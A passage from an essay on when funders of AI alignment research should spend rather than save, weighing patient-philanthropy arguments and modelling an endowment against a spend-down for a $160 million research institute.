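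Trammell's argument also depends on what other donors do. In Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), patient funders of a shared good often invest everything for a long time because less patient funders are already paying for it. In *Phil Trammell*, an online discussion of his work, Trammell considered two equally rich funders of a narrow cause, one perfectly patient and the other about as impatient as most people. He guessed that the patient funder should start spending after about fifty years.

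Alignment already has a large, impatient funder in Coefficient Giving, so by Trammell's reasoning another donor might do better to save. But fifty years is too long to save for alignment, because even the expert panel puts the chance of AGI by 2065 at 75 per cent, assuming it arrives this century.

Critics also question the general case for waiting. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* describes a hypothetical donor who gives $10 billion to poor people, who invest it at 7 per cent and have $8.68 trillion a century later. Recipients can be patient too, so a donor doesn't have to keep the money for it to grow. An alignment funder could likewise give an institute its whole grant at the start and let the institute decide how much to save.

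*Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends that both patient and urgent donors spend now, which suggests that patience alone doesn't settle when to spend. Habit may influence the decision more than it should. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, MacAskill notes that charities and foundations differ greatly on when to spend, and suspects some sort of bias.

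### Illustration: an endowment or a spend-down

Suppose a donor gives an institute $160 million, the size of Coefficient's grant to Resolution, and each researcher costs $500,000 a year before compute. The institute could treat the money as an endowment, investing it and using the returns to fund its work indefinitely. At 4 per cent after inflation, the returns would be $6.4 million a year, enough for about 13 researchers. Or it could choose a spend-down, using up the capital itself within a set period. Over four years it would have $40 million a year, enough for 80 researchers, even if the unspent money earned nothing.

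| Plan | Researchers | Researcher-years after 4 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 13 | 51 | 128 | 320 |
| Ten-year spend-down | 32 | 128 | 320 | 320 |
| Four-year spend-down | 80 | 320 | 320 | 320 |

An endowment that started in 2027 would catch up with the other plans in total research in 2052, two years after the expert panel's median date for AGI. A donor would need to be fairly sure of long timelines to choose it for the amount of research alone. But its 13 staff could maintain methods and a reputation for decades, whereas the 80-person institute would have to raise more money or dismiss everyone after four years. The ten-year plan avoids both the endowment's small staff and the larger institute's early deadline, and its 32 people are enough for several lines of research.

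### Illustration: dividing 100 units between now and later

A simple model shows how a funder might split its money. Suppose it has 100 units, spends x now and keeps the rest for later, and there is a probability p that later work comes too late to matter. Returns diminish with the square root of spending, so four times the money produces twice the result. The expected value is

√x + (1 − p)√(100 − x)

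This is highest when one more unit would add the same expected value in either period, which happens at

x = 100 / (1 + (1 − p)²)

| Chance that later work comes too late | Spend now | Keep for later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 4 |

The funder always saves some of its budget because the last few units spent now add little. If returns didn't diminish, it should spend everything now whenever p was above zero.

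The model also assumes that savings earn nothing and that later work, if it arrives in time, is worth no more than present work. With p at 0.5, ten years of 4 per cent returns would lower the best share to spend now from 80 to 73 per cent. If later work were instead twice as valuable, perhaps because researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves with better tools, the share would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. The model leaves out the possibility that early spending trains the people who do the later work, which would raise the share.

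The hardest number to estimate is p. It differs from the chance that powerful AI will have arrived, because alignment research might still matter after that, and might even matter more. A wrong guess does little harm here, though. If p is really 0.5, a funder who plans for 0.2 or 0.8 loses only about 2 to 4 per cent of the best possible value.

More detailed models give different answers. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concludes that funders as a group should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. In most cases, the best schedule was 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only the interest. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5 per cent a year, even on an aggressive timeline, but states that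 the model is not correct. An endowment paying out 4 per cent a year falls below Cook and Corlouer's range, while a four-year spend-down starts at 25 per cent, within it.

If the institute with $160 million took p to be 0.5 and followed the simple model, it would spend $128 million over four years on 64 researchers and keep $32 million in reserve. The reserve would pay for all 64 for one more year, or for 16 for another four years. The institute could still adopt a charter and model-access contracts like those in the worked design, which cost little compared with an endowment. By the end of the fourth year, its funders would know whether the forecasts for 2027 had been right and could then decide whether to pay for another decade.
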